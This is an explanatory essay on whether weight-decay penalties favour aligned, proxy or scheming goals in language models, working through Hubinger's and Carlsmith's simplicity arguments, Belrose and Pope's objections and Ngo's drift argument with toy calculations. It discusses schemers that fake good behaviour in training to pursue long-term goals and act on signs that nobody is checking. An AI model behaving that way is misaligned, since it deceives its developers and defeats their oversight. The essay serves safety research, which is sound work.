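# How weight-norm penalties price a goal that reuses a model's existing features

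## What a weight-norm penalty charges for, and where a goal sits in a network

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers, layer after layer. The multipliers are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on the training data. Many settings of the weights would usually do equally well on that data, so the setting that training reaches depends partly on factors unrelated to accuracy. A penalty on the size of the weights is one of the oldest of these factors and is still standard in language-model training.

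AI safety researchers study such pressures because they might help distinguish models with different goals. A capable model may come to have a goal, in the sense that it makes plans and picks actions to bring something about. Two models with quite different goals can behave identically throughout training, in which case their training scores can't distinguish them. The weight penalty might, if one goal needs larger weights than the other. A model that understands the world already has internal representations of honesty, money, reward and so on, and a goal can reuse them. The goal then adds to the penalty only through the weights needed for that reuse, and the question is how this addition differs from goal to goal.

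### The penalty

The squared weight norm of a network is the sum of the squares of all its weights. For a network with three weights, 3, −1 and 2, it is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Doubling a weight quadruples what it adds to the sum, so large weights count disproportionately. What a weight adds depends only on its size, not on what the network uses it for. Suppose a weight of 2 is in the part of a network that detects rain, and both a weather forecast and a decision about umbrellas depend on that detector. The weight adds 4 to the squared norm, just as it would if only the forecast depended on it. Two separate detectors with a weight of 2 each would add 8.

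Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks weights. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write it as

new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight − α × gradient

where the gradient is the slope of the training loss (the network's error) with respect to that weight, α is the learning rate, and λ sets the strength of the decay. In plain gradient descent this is the same thing as a penalty on the squared norm. To see why, add (μ/2) × squared norm to the loss. The slope of the extra term with respect to a weight θ is μθ, so each step subtracts an extra αμθ. With μ = λ/α that comes to λθ, which is exactly what decay subtracts.

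The penalty and weight decay are not equivalent under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient using that weight's gradient history. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no single penalty strength reproduces decay for such optimisers, and they propose a variant, AdamW, that applies the decay as a separate step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes AdamW as common in language-model training, with 0.1 as a kind of default decay strength. AdamW multiplies the decay strength by the learning rate, so at an illustrative learning rate of 0.0003, decay shrinks each weight by 0.003 per cent per step. After 100,000 such steps, a weight that receives no gradient from the loss would be down to about 5 per cent of its starting size. The calculations below assume the plain penalty, so they are an idealisation for models trained with AdamW.

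Han and colleagues say that the main role of weight decay has also changed, from improving generalisation when training went over the same data many times to helping optimisation stay stable and converge in a single pass over a huge dataset. Decay still reduces the weight norm. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares billion-parameter models with and without decay, and the norm is consistently higher without it, even in single-pass runs where decay did not improve performance. Neither set of experiments measures whether this pull towards small norms is strong enough to determine which goal a model ends up with.

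### The goals in question

The target of an aligned goal is what the developers intended. A proxy goal has a different target, which correlated with the intended one in training but can diverge from it. A scheming goal is a long-term goal that a model pursues by behaving well in training, typically because good behaviour now brings power later.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether trained models will fake good behaviour, sorts models into four classes. Its running example is a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins within an episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to optimise. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, uses three classes in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and in all three the model fully understands what the developers want and behaves perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the intended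 target written into its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to its understanding of that target in its world model, the part of the network that represents how the world works, whatever the network's goal. A deceptively aligned model has a different long-term goal and acts as if it shares the developers' target.

| Goal | Gold-coin version | Carlsmith's class | Hubinger's class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
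| Aligned | Gold coins on this episode | Training saint | Internally or corrigibly aligned |
| Proxy | Anything gold on this episode | Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | None; a starting point that training later replaces |
| Proxy | A high reward on this episode | Reward-on-the-episode seeker | No obvious place; nearest is a pointer to human approval |
| Scheming | For instance, gold coins for all time | Schemer | Deceptively aligned |

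The categories match only loosely. A training saint pursues whatever training rewards, which is what the developers intended only if they rewarded the right thing. Hubinger has no final class for ordinary proxies because he assumes training thorough enough to expose them all. Carlsmith drops the distinction between internal and corrigible alignment because he can't see what a "direct representation" of gold coins could be other than a pointer to the model's concept of gold coins. In a comment that Carlsmith prints, Hubinger replied that he also expects goals to be pointers nearly always, and that he keeps the internal case mostly for teaching.

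We can define the distinction precisely in terms of weights, though neither author defines it this way. Either some weights compute the target from scratch and do nothing else, which makes them a dedicated goal circuit, or some weights take the target from what the world model already computes.

### What two models share

Hubinger pictures a model as a world model, an optimisation procedure that works out how to reach a goal, and the goal itself. He doubts that real models will look like this but finds the picture good enough to reason with. He argues that any model that does well on hard tasks needs essentially the same world model and optimisation procedure, so models differ in complexity mainly through their goals. He thinks scheming goals are the simplest, because any long-term goal can lead to scheming.

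His complexity is a length of code. Carrying the picture over to weight norms is a further step, but the addition at least is safe there. Put every weight into exactly one group, and

squared norm of the network = squared norm of the world-model weights + squared norm of the planning weights + squared norm of the goal-specific weights

holds exactly, because a sum of squares splits however one likes. Now take two models with identical world-model weights and identical planning weights. Subtract one total from the other and the first two terms vanish, whether the world model's share is ten or ten million. What remains is the difference in marginal norm cost, the extra squared norm that each goal needs once the world model is in place.

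The terms cancel only if the two models have the same world-model weights, not just the same knowledge. A goal that takes hold by altering those weights changes their contribution to the squared norm. Moving an existing weight from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.21, while a new weight of 0.1 adds only 0.01. Moving the same existing weight from 1 to 0.9 subtracts 0.19, although the world model may then predict a little worse and the loss may rise. A goal that works through small changes to large existing weights can therefore add far more or far less to the penalty than the size of the changes would suggest.

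The planning term may not cancel either. A schemer has to reason about why good behaviour serves its goal and when to stop behaving, and Carlsmith thinks this could take additional parameters, especially in a model whose goal-directedness is a messy bundle of habits. Answering a similar question at his talk, Hubinger said that the extra reasoning happens in the activations, the temporary numbers a network computes on each run, so it needs more computation but not more weights. That seems right for a model with a general planner that already works out means to ends. For a messy model, Carlsmith's concern still applies, so a schemer and a training saint do not share their planning weights.

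### The price of reading one feature

How much the goal-specific weights add to the penalty depends on what they attach to. The usual picture of this comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A layer's activations are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and in this picture each feature has its own direction in the space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Computing a feature may take many layers, but once it lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step, so reusing it adds little to the penalty.

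*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that treating features as directions is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the term "feature" is itself hard to define. If a concept isn't represented as a direction, the penalty given below doesn't apply as it stands.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) represents each feature as a vector whose direction and length describe how the network encodes it, and uses a second vector, the readout, to model how the feature is extracted. The amplitude *a* of a feature is the length of its vector, which is how strongly the feature shows up in the activations when it is fully present. A goal's readout is the set of weights through which existing features steer behaviour.

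Suppose a goal needs the feature to arrive at strength *g* wherever the network chooses its actions. The arriving signal is the readout's weight along the feature's direction, multiplied by *a*. Any part of the readout that points in another direction adds to the norm and contributes nothing to the signal, so the cheapest readout lies entirely along the feature. Its length must be *g*/*a*, and its squared norm is (*g*/*a*)². For *g* = 1:

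| Amplitude *a* | Weight needed | Added squared norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

This elementary derivation does not come from Masip and colleagues, who study why networks forget, but their analysis is relevant to it. If further training shrinks a feature and leaves the readout unchanged, the next layer receives a weaker signal. If the feature's amplitude falls from 10 to 5, the readout has to double to restore the signal's old strength, and the penalty on it rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

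The weights earlier in the network that produce a feature's amplitude also add to the penalty. They count toward the goal's share only if they supply extra amplitude that the goal alone requires, and not if the world model already keeps the feature that large.

Overlap between features raises the penalty. Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement they call superposition. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between the wanted feature and one neighbour (0 if they are perpendicular, close to 1 if they nearly coincide). A readout unaffected by the neighbour can use only the part of the wanted feature that is perpendicular to it, so the smallest possible penalty is (*g*/*a*)² / (1 − *c*²). Compared with no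 overlap, the penalty is 1 per cent higher at *c* = 0.1, a third higher at 0.5, and more than five times as large at 0.9. With more features than dimensions, a readout generally cannot cancel all the neighbours at once, so some noise remains.

The squared norm can differ from the measures of simplicity common in the debate about scheming. Carlsmith separates two of these. Re-writing simplicity is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python, and parameter simplicity is, roughly, how few parameters the network uses to encode it. Ten thousand weights of 0.01 add 1 to the squared norm, the same as a single weight of 1, despite using ten thousand times as many parameters. "Multiply by a million" is a very short program, but a single weight of that size adds a trillion. An argument that a goal is simple in Carlsmith's senses therefore doesn't show that it adds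 little to the weight-decay penalty.

### A crisp goal and a diffuse one

We can return to the gold-coin model and give it made-up numbers. Its world model has features for "gold coin", round, flat, gold-coloured and shiny. Each has amplitude 3, and their directions are all perpendicular to one another. The goal has to deliver a signal of strength 1 when a coin is in view.

A crisp goal depends on one or a few features, or on a dedicated circuit. The version that reads only the "gold coin" feature needs a weight of 0.33, which adds 0.11 to the penalty. The version with its own coin detector, built up from pixels and used only for this goal, might need 200 weights of 0.3. These add 18 to the penalty, not counting any weights that read the detector's output.

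A diffuse goal reads many features, each with a small weight. Here it could take a quarter of its signal from each of round, flat, gold-coloured and shiny, with four weights of about 0.083. Together they add 0.028 to the penalty, a quarter of what the crisp goal's single weight adds, because the penalty squares each weight and several small weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight with the same total. On a real coin, both goals produce the same signal. On a gold cupcake, which is round, gold-coloured and shiny but not flat, the crisp goal's signal is zero and the diffuse goal's is 0.75. In this instance, the goal with the smaller penalty is a proxy, close to the one in Carlsmith's example of a model that goes for anything gold.

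A model may have no single feature for a target such as helpfulness, in which case an aligned goal would have to be diffuse. A crisp goal can also be a proxy for the intended one. Hubinger describes a video-game agent that researchers trained to fetch a gold coin. The coin always lay at the right edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of learning to fetch the coin.

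## The case that scheming goals are cheapest, and the reply that all goals cost about the same

The gold-coin example took each target as given. Training doesn't fix the model's target in advance, so a pressure towards goals that add little to the weight norm could also influence which target the model ends up with. Hubinger's argument for expecting schemers builds on this. Nearly any long-term goal can motivate good behaviour in training, so a schemer's goal can be whichever one the pressure favours most, whereas an aligned goal has to be the one the developers intended, even if the pressure favours others.

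### Hubinger's argument

The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers two cases separately. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each run learned first. Under low path dependence, they converge on essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, and his argument about simple goals applies to that case, because a penalty can determine which goal a model gets only if training can reach the goal with the lowest penalty.

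Some of Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence concerns weights directly. He cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent arrives at a particular function with a probability similar to that of getting the same function by drawing weights at random from a Gaussian (a bell curve) and keeping only the draws that fit the data. He takes this to mean that a Gaussian prior on the weights explains most of deep learning's bias toward some functions over others.

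The Gaussian prior is the closest the talk comes to a weight-norm penalty. If every weight comes from a bell curve centered at zero with spread σ, the log of the probability density at a given setting of the weights is a constant minus (squared norm)/(2σ²). The setting that fits the data with the smallest squared norm therefore has the highest density. But the probability of a function is the total over all the settings that implement it, so a function implemented by many settings with slightly larger norms can be more probable than a function implemented by a single setting with a small norm. The prior and the penalty can therefore rank functions differently.

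The argument itself compares the simplest goal in each of Hubinger's three classes, since he takes the models to be otherwise alike:

- An internally aligned model has to contain the whole training objective.
- A corrigibly aligned model has to contain the simplest "ground truth" that always leads it to the right target in its world model.
- A deceptively aligned model needs only the simplest thing it could care about over the long term, which might be paperclips, stamps or gold coins.

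As the developers' objective gets more complicated, the aligned goals take longer to describe, while the description of the deceptive goal stays the same length. Hubinger concludes that training should eventually favor the deceptive goal.

He illustrates the trouble with ground truths by describing a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is short, but it fails if the duckling sees a human first. A model could similarly aim at whatever a certain computer encodes, or at whatever the head of the company says. Thorough training would include cases where each of these differs from what the developers want, and the model would perform worse on them. A schemer avoids this problem because, once it learns what the developers want, it uses that knowledge to do well in training, which serves its own goal.

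Hubinger grants that schemers are slower, since they have to reason from their long-term goal to good behaviour. He doesn't expect this to prevent scheming, because he thinks a strong preference for fast models makes them generalise badly. A weight-norm penalty doesn't penalise running time, so schemers' extra reasoning time adds nothing to the norm if every model has the same planner.

### Pointing at a concept

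In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith asks how much simpler a schemer is than other models. Even a schemer needs the concepts of honesty, helpfulness and reward to behave well in training, so every candidate model already represents them. The models can still differ in how much extra complexity it takes to make one of these concepts the model's goal.

His example is pleasure and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may well be harder to represent, but once a mind has both concepts, it isn't clear that aiming at wabi-sabi takes more parameters than aiming at pleasure. If the goal amounts to "go for that", there is no obvious reason for "that" to be longer when it refers to something complicated.

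One could answer that simple concepts are also simple to look up. Carlsmith imagines a database in which pleasure is entry 15 and wabi-sabi is entry 125,355, so the address of wabi-sabi takes a few more bits. He points out that this answer assumes a specific account of how models store and retrieve concepts, and that the account still needs a reason why simpler concepts would be simpler to look up.

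Carlsmith finds a better version of the argument by leaving out storage and supposing only that some concepts may be easier to point at than others. If a model's concepts were ranked from easiest to hardest to point at, the intended goal might be entry 12,634, reward might be entry 35,364, and at least one goal that would motivate scheming might be among the first hundred. The easiest of these goals to point at would then produce a schemer. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make a simplicity argument about finished models. It keeps Hubinger's central point, that schemers have a wider choice of goals, without assuming that human values take a long description.

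### Two upper bounds on the saving

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. He assumes that a trillion-parameter model knows at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty and uses at most 1 per cent of its capacity for them. That is at most ten billion parameters, or a million per concept. If the simplest scheming goal takes one parameter, a schemer that leaves honesty out of its goal saves at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model. He considers this estimate conservative, noting that an unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words. With that many concepts, each would take at most 20,000 parameters.

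The calculation gives an average, so it bounds the number of parameters honesty needs only if honesty needs no more than the average concept of its kind. It also assigns each parameter to one concept, but in a real network many concepts may share the same weights.

To estimate how many parameters a model needs to point to a goal, Carlsmith supposes that its world model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. He assumes that the model's encoding is reasonably efficient, that the simplest non-scheming goal that earns full reward has an address of roughly average length, and that one bit takes one parameter. A scheming goal then saves at most 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model. The number of concepts hardly affects this estimate because address length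 grows only with the logarithm of that number; a million concepts would need 20 bits. Carlsmith expects the details of such an argument to get tricky and doesn't try to work them out.

Both bounds can be roughly converted to squared norm. A million weights of typical size 0.01 add 100 to the squared norm, while reading an existing feature with amplitude 3 adds 0.11, as in the gold-coin example. The million-parameter figure therefore describes a dedicated goal circuit, which here adds about 900 times as much to the squared norm as reusing the concept does. This is the difference between building a new circuit and reusing an existing feature, and an aligned model can reuse features as easily as a scheming model can.

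The 50-parameter figure changes more, because a network reads a feature as a direction instead of looking it up by address. A direction in a layer of 10,000 numbers generally involves nearly all of them, so the pointer could take 10,000 weights where Carlsmith allows 50. But if each weight is about 0.0033, their squares still add up to 0.11.

His intuition about wabi-sabi still holds when stated in terms of weight norms. If two features have the same amplitude and overlap equally with their neighbours, reading either one adds the same amount to the weight-norm penalty, however complicated the concepts they represent.

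However, the ceiling on the penalty does not hold. The penalty for a readout grows with the inverse square of the feature's amplitude, so reading a feature with amplitude 0.1 at strength 1 adds 100, whether the model has a thousand concepts or 2^50. The only limit is the penalty for the alternatives. In the gold-coin example, the separate coin detector added 18, so building it adds less than reading the existing feature when that feature's amplitude is below about 0.24.

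### How much a wider choice is worth

In norm terms, then, the cheapest target is the feature with the largest amplitude, not the simplest concept. A schemer's advantage is that it can use the largest feature among all those that would motivate scheming, while an aligned goal has to use the feature that matches the developers' intentions. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith does this calculation, but it is short. If the intended feature has amplitude 3 and each goal needs a signal of strength 1:

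| Amplitude of the schemer's target | Added squared norm | Saving over the aligned goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.083 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.110 |

The aligned goal's readout has a penalty of 0.111, and no readout can have a penalty below zero, so a scheming goal can reduce the penalty by at most 0.111. This is the kind of cap Carlsmith was looking for, and it holds however many scheming goals there are.

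Adding more possible scheming targets also brings diminishing returns. Suppose the targets' amplitudes follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The largest of a thousand would typically be around 4.6 and the largest of a million around 5.4, which lowers the schemer's weight-norm penalty from 0.047 to 0.034. If a few features are far larger than the rest, the schemer gets closer to the cap with fewer targets.

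The cap is reassuring only if the aligned goal incurs a small weight-norm penalty, and the duckling example suggests why it might not. The directions for "what the developers want" and "what the developers will approve of" may lie very close together in the model's activations. An aligned goal has to respond only to what the developers want, since thorough training punishes confusing the two. If the cosine between the directions is 0.9, a readout that responds to the first but not the second incurs a penalty of 0.58 instead of 0.11. A schemer's own goal doesn't need to be that precise. It could want an imprecise mix of coins, medals and gold leaf over the long term and still behave perfectly, because its behaviour comes from reasoning about what the developers want. This seems to me the most promising way to apply Hubinger's argument to weight norms, and it depends on how many other concepts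 have directions close to that of the intended one.

Under a weight-norm penalty, a saving of a few tenths can decide which of two goals has the lower loss. The parts two models share cancel, so a saving of 0.11 lowers the penalised loss by (μ/2) × 0.11 in a network of any size. With an illustrative penalty strength of μ = 0.001, that is 0.000055. Carlsmith compares his savings with the size of the whole model, which makes them look negligible, but that is the wrong comparison for this penalty. If the two goals produce identical behaviour, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower penalised loss. But the ranking reverses if scheming raises the unpenalised loss by even slightly more than 0.000055.

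Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires is probably a bigger disadvantage than a more complicated goal. In his toy calculation, deciding to behave well for strategic reasons takes ten of a model's 10,000 serial steps, or 0.1 per cent of the computation it could have used for the task. A more complicated goal takes up at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. He also allows that training may not select precisely enough for either difference to matter.

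The same saving looks bigger in bits, the unit Hubinger prefers. He asks how many bits of extra selection developers would need to get an aligned model instead of a schemer, and he'd be fairly comfortable with 10 but much less so with 10,000. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ, a difference *D* in squared norm between two settings of the weights corresponds to *D*/(2σ² ln 2) bits. For *D* = 0.11, that is about 200 bits if σ is 0.02, but only 8 if σ is 0.1. Even 200 bits may not be many, since Carlsmith notes that a hundred training updates that each halve the remaining possibilities provide 100 bits.

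### Hydrogen and the features that training makes large

Taken literally, the simplicity argument has the odd implication that schemers might want something unrelated to their training. Suppose that training selects very hard for simple goals, that this favours schemers, and that the path of training makes no difference. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed world model, as Carlsmith imagines, training should tend to produce schemers that want hydrogen, even if the training tasks involved gold coins and never hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored. People who describe how a schemer might arise usually give it a goal connected to training, such as gold things for all time.

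A defender of the argument can reply that concepts that matter in training become simpler to pursue. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible, but points out that the intended goal and the reward should then become simpler too, since few things matter more in training.

The norm version doesn't predict hydrogen in the first place, because the penalty helps to determine how large each feature is. Suppose *k* later computations each need a feature at strength 1. Let the weights that produce the feature at amplitude *a* add *ca*² to the squared norm, where *c* is a constant. The *k* readouts add *k*/*a*², so the total is

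*ca*² + *k*/*a*²

which is smallest when *a* = (*k*/*c*)^(1/4). At that amplitude, one more readout adds √(*c*/*k*). With *c* = 1, a feature with 81 uses has amplitude 3 and costs 0.11 to read once more, and a feature with 10,000 uses has amplitude 10 and costs 0.01. Larger amplitudes make the feature more expensive to produce and cheaper to read, so it pays to enlarge the features that many computations read. This is a simplified derivation in which one layer produces the feature and every use needs the same strength, but it suggests that the cheap targets are the ones a network already uses heavily.

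A feature for hydrogen helps a language model predict chemistry textbooks and not much else. The reward that the model itself will later receive also has little role while it is first learning to predict text. The heavily used features at that stage presumably include grammar, topic, and what the speaker is trying to do. Reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and training reinforces what scores well, makes the developers' wishes relevant to every task. The features representing those wishes should then grow in amplitude if the network uses them to choose its actions, but no experiment cited by Hubinger or Carlsmith measures whether they do.

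Even if amplitude counts against some scheming goals, others remain good candidates. People write a lot about money, status, winning and power, and a model could have any of these as a long-term goal. Carlsmith similarly concedes that there may still be scheming goals that mattered in training and are simpler than the intended one. So amplitude counts much less against schemers in general than against hydrogen maximisers.

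The scheming goal that adds least to the weight penalty may have the same target as the intended goal. A model whose goal is gold coins for all time can read the same "gold coin" feature as a model whose goal is gold coins in this episode, with the same penalty for reading it. The goals then differ only in time horizon. Hubinger regards making the model's existing proxies long-term as a small modification for gradient descent. It's hard to say which horizon requires more weight. Limiting the goal to this episode may require a readout from whatever represents the episode's end, and extending it to all time may require the planner to respond more strongly to distant outcomes.

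The model may already have some of the readouts as well. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that the human-like prior models get from pretraining is mostly benign and gives very low probability to a helpful but scheming agent that tries very hard at maths and programming problems. Part of this argument can be restated in terms of weight norms. To predict what an honest character says, a network needs weights through which honesty influences words, and a goal that reuses those weights adds almost nothing to the penalty. But fiction and history also contain plenty of schemers, so pretraining probably provides some of the weights for scheming too.

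### Storing the objective or working it out

In the argument so far, the aligned model needs a permanent connection to its target, while the schemer works out what the developers want whenever it needs to. Some of Hubinger's readers doubted that this difference gives the schemer any advantage. In a discussion of the talk, one of them argued that an aligned model must also be able to use whatever procedure the schemer uses to work out what the developers want. The aligned model's goal could then be a pointer to that procedure's output, and neither this pointer nor the schemer's pointer to its own arbitrary target is obviously more complex than the other.

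Hubinger's first response was that the schemer needs no additional knowledge, since every capable model has to know what its developers want. But if every model has that knowledge, every model could have a goal that points to it, so this response doesn't settle the matter. After a conversation with him, the reader reported agreeing in a more specific setting. If training strongly favours simplicity, the world model may be extremely compressed, possibly little more than a model of physics, with nearly everything else worked out at run time. The weights would then contain no representation of the developers' objective for a goal to point to, so a goal aimed directly at that objective would have to encode it in full. An arbitrary simple goal, combined with general reasoning about power, would need less encoding and produce the same behaviour.

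The disagreement seems to depend mainly on this assumption about the world model. If the model represents what the developers want as a feature in a consistent direction, an aligned goal needs one readout, but if the model has to reconstruct it from physics each time, there may be no stable feature for the goal to read.

Current language models look much more like the former. Carlsmith observes that a model such as GPT-4 plausibly already represents honesty, helpfulness and reward. We should also expect this because a network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't derive human intentions from physics in a single pass, and because a concept that helps with millions of predictions reduces the loss by much more than its weights add to the penalty.

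The dispute came up again in the comments on Carlsmith's report, where Hubinger compared a schemer with a "sycophantic" model, one that aims directly at doing well in training. He said the main question was whether it is easier to memorise pointers to the relevant facts in the world model or to deduce those facts from some goal. He was unsure which of the two models training would favour, but thought both would probably beat an aligned model in most of the cases that matter.

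A critic replied that reasoning at run time needs circuits, and that each circuit restricts the values the weights can take. The critic compared this to an image generator that first draws a llama internally, deletes it, and then draws what the user asked for. The number of possible llamas doesn't make such networks common, because each network needs circuits for drawing and deleting a llama. Hubinger agreed that run-time reasoning restricts the weights, but he denied that storing the result must restrict them less, since by the same argument a network would do best to memorise its entire training data.

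Under a norm penalty, the critic's objection applies only to machinery specific to scheming, such as checks on whether it is time to stop behaving well. A general planner doesn't add to the difference in penalty between scheming and non-scheming models, because every model has one.

Models that reason at length before answering can derive things in writing that no layer represents, which gives a schemer more room to deduce good behaviour from a distant goal at run time. However, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that the same weights generate short reasoning, long reasoning and final answers. When a model has to answer quickly, it has little opportunity for that deduction, and a direct readout of the intended target would help. Once that readout exists, it is also available during long reasoning, with no further increase in the weight norm.

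### Whether a model has a slot for its goal

These arguments assume that training could replace a model's goal without changing the rest of the network. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) don't expect networks to be built that way. Drawing on an essay by Beren Millidge, they argue that a separate slot for the goal is inefficient, because the network has to keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal in case another goal needs it, and can't use shortcuts that work only for the present goal. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They think that a model learns a collection of context-dependent heuristics, and that people may then describe its behaviour as pursuing a goal.

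Weight decay gives this objection some support, since it should tend to shrink weights that are useful only for pursuing goals that never arise in training. But developers now train models on a huge variety of tasks, with a different objective in nearly every prompt. A model would use a general planner constantly in such training, and the planner's weights may well have a smaller total norm than the weights needed for a separate set of heuristics for each task.

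If Belrose and Pope are right about the architecture, a goal consists largely of small changes to weights that also do other things, so the penalty on a single readout is a poor guide to how much the goal adds to the total weight-norm penalty.

Their second objection applies even if a network does contain an explicit objective. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system as a whole would not necessarily pursue fewer lawsuits by any means available. With enough proposals, it would more likely find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. For norm accounting, this means that a readout that adds little to the weight norm can score options without being a goal in the sense that the scheming argument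 needs.

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that explicit goals do help explain behaviour. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and the purchase depends on a representation of that goal. If models reason strategically about explicit goals as people do, he thinks they have goals in a fairly robust sense. He also grants that if models have goals only in a much weaker sense, scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis. His reply supports the existence of represented goals, but it doesn't show that they sit in a slot whose contents training can replace without affecting the rest of the network.

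Belrose and Pope also object to simplicity arguments in general. They say that "simple" is ambiguous and that, by the same reasoning, networks should overfit, since a network that outputs a constant on all unseen data is simpler than one that generalises. Carlsmith doubts the parallel, because fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function doesn't seem simple to him. A squared norm at least removes the ambiguity, because one can compute it for both networks and see which is smaller. Carlsmith also worries that if training prefers simple functions because patterns in the world are simple, that reason doesn't extend to goals, since there is no true goal for the model to discover. Weight decay avoids this problem because it shrinks the weights behind a goal just as it shrinks any others.

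Belrose and Pope also offer some positive evidence against scheming. Networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, and a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Large responses to small differences do need large weights somewhere, but a sign that is subtle in the input can be strong inside the network. If the world model already represents "nobody is checking this" at a high amplitude, for instance because doing so helps predict how people behave, the network needs only a small readout to act on it.

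## The case that the penalty wears away a schemer's goal

The simplicity argument is about which finished model has the smaller penalty. But if a model becomes a schemer halfway through training, weight decay still acts on it at every remaining step. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that this should change the model's hidden goal and may even remove it.

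Suppose a schemer wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and behaves well in training so that it can do so later. A goal of making staples would produce the same good behaviour. If the weights can represent the staples goal more simply, Ngo expects regularisation (the general name for pressures such as weight decay) to move the model slowly from paperclips to staples. He adds that it would probably be simpler still for the model to drop the hidden goal and value what training rewards for its own sake. A model that started out misaligned could then become aligned if it had to act aligned for long enough, which Ngo says sometimes happens to people too.

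In the usual story about scheming, good behaviour protects the model's goal. Carlsmith calls the strict version of this story the crystallisation hypothesis in *The goal-guarding hypothesis (Section 2.3.1.1 of "Scheming AIs")*. On this hypothesis, once a model behaves well for strategic reasons, its goal already directs its abilities at earning reward, so training gains nothing by altering the goal. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that many different goals would direct the model's abilities at reward equally well. The goal's content then makes no difference to performance, so it can drift among the goals that motivate scheming. A weight penalty would push this drift toward goals that need smaller weights.

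### Where the drift ends

The forum user alexrjl shares Ngo's premise that weight decay simplifies a network wherever this doesn't harm the training loss, but also applies it to aligned models. The intuition comes mostly from the clean-up phase in grokking, when small networks remove circuits they no longer need. On this view, even a perfectly aligned model should drift towards a simple proxy for its goal. It could prevent this only by realising this was happening and helping the developers freeze the relevant weights, which alexrjl thinks would be extremely hard.

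Ngo and alexrjl agree that the weights move towards whichever goal produces the same training behaviour with the smallest penalty, but they disagree about which goal that is. In the gold-coin example, reading a coin's surface features added less to the penalty than reading "gold coin", so weight decay would favour the proxy as long as training contained no gold cupcakes. With enough cupcakes in the data, the proxy would make mistakes and the loss would rise. Better training data can therefore stop the drift alexrjl describes, at least for proxies that the developers think to test. It can't stop a schemer's goal from changing from paperclips to staples, or turn a perfect schemer into an aligned model, because all of these models would avoid the cupcakes in training. The better outcome Ngo describes has to come from differences in how much the goals, or the reasoning that goes with them, add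 to the penalty.

### Whether "get high reward" is cheaper than paperclips

Ngo pictures the schemer's reasoning as a chain in which the misaligned goal leads to the thought "I should get high reward", which leads to the behaviour that training rewards. Representing the misaligned goal takes some complexity, so removing it would make the model simpler. The middle thought could also be "I should behave in aligned ways", and then removing the goal would leave an aligned model. But if the developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, a model with this second thought needs extra complexity to match the rewarded behaviour.

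A commenter whom another participant calls Johannes asked why the rewarded goal would be the simplest one. Writing the developers' reward function into the goal presumably takes more than writing in a simple misaligned goal. The model would need a pointer to the reward function instead, and it isn't clear that the pointer is simpler than a goal of making paperclips. Johannes granted that the pointer would be simple if the weights already represented the reward function, but expected any fixed representation to be imperfect. A schemer could do better by working out what earns reward in each new situation, given enough computation and memory at run time.

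The pointer is a readout of the reward feature, so the weight-norm penalty on it depends on that feature's amplitude. An imperfect representation of reward increases the loss rather than the size of the weights. A model that aims at reward can also work out the details at run time.

The size of the reward feature is a separate dispute. Elsewhere in the same thread, Ngo says he expects reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and only loosely related to what the model observes. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that reward looks like one more kind of data with a central role in training, and that some training methods teach a model to predict it directly. If Christiano is right, the readout adds little to the weight-norm penalty. Ngo's scepticism counts against the reward-seeking outcome in his own note, but it applies less to a schemer, which has to understand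 reward in order to scheme.

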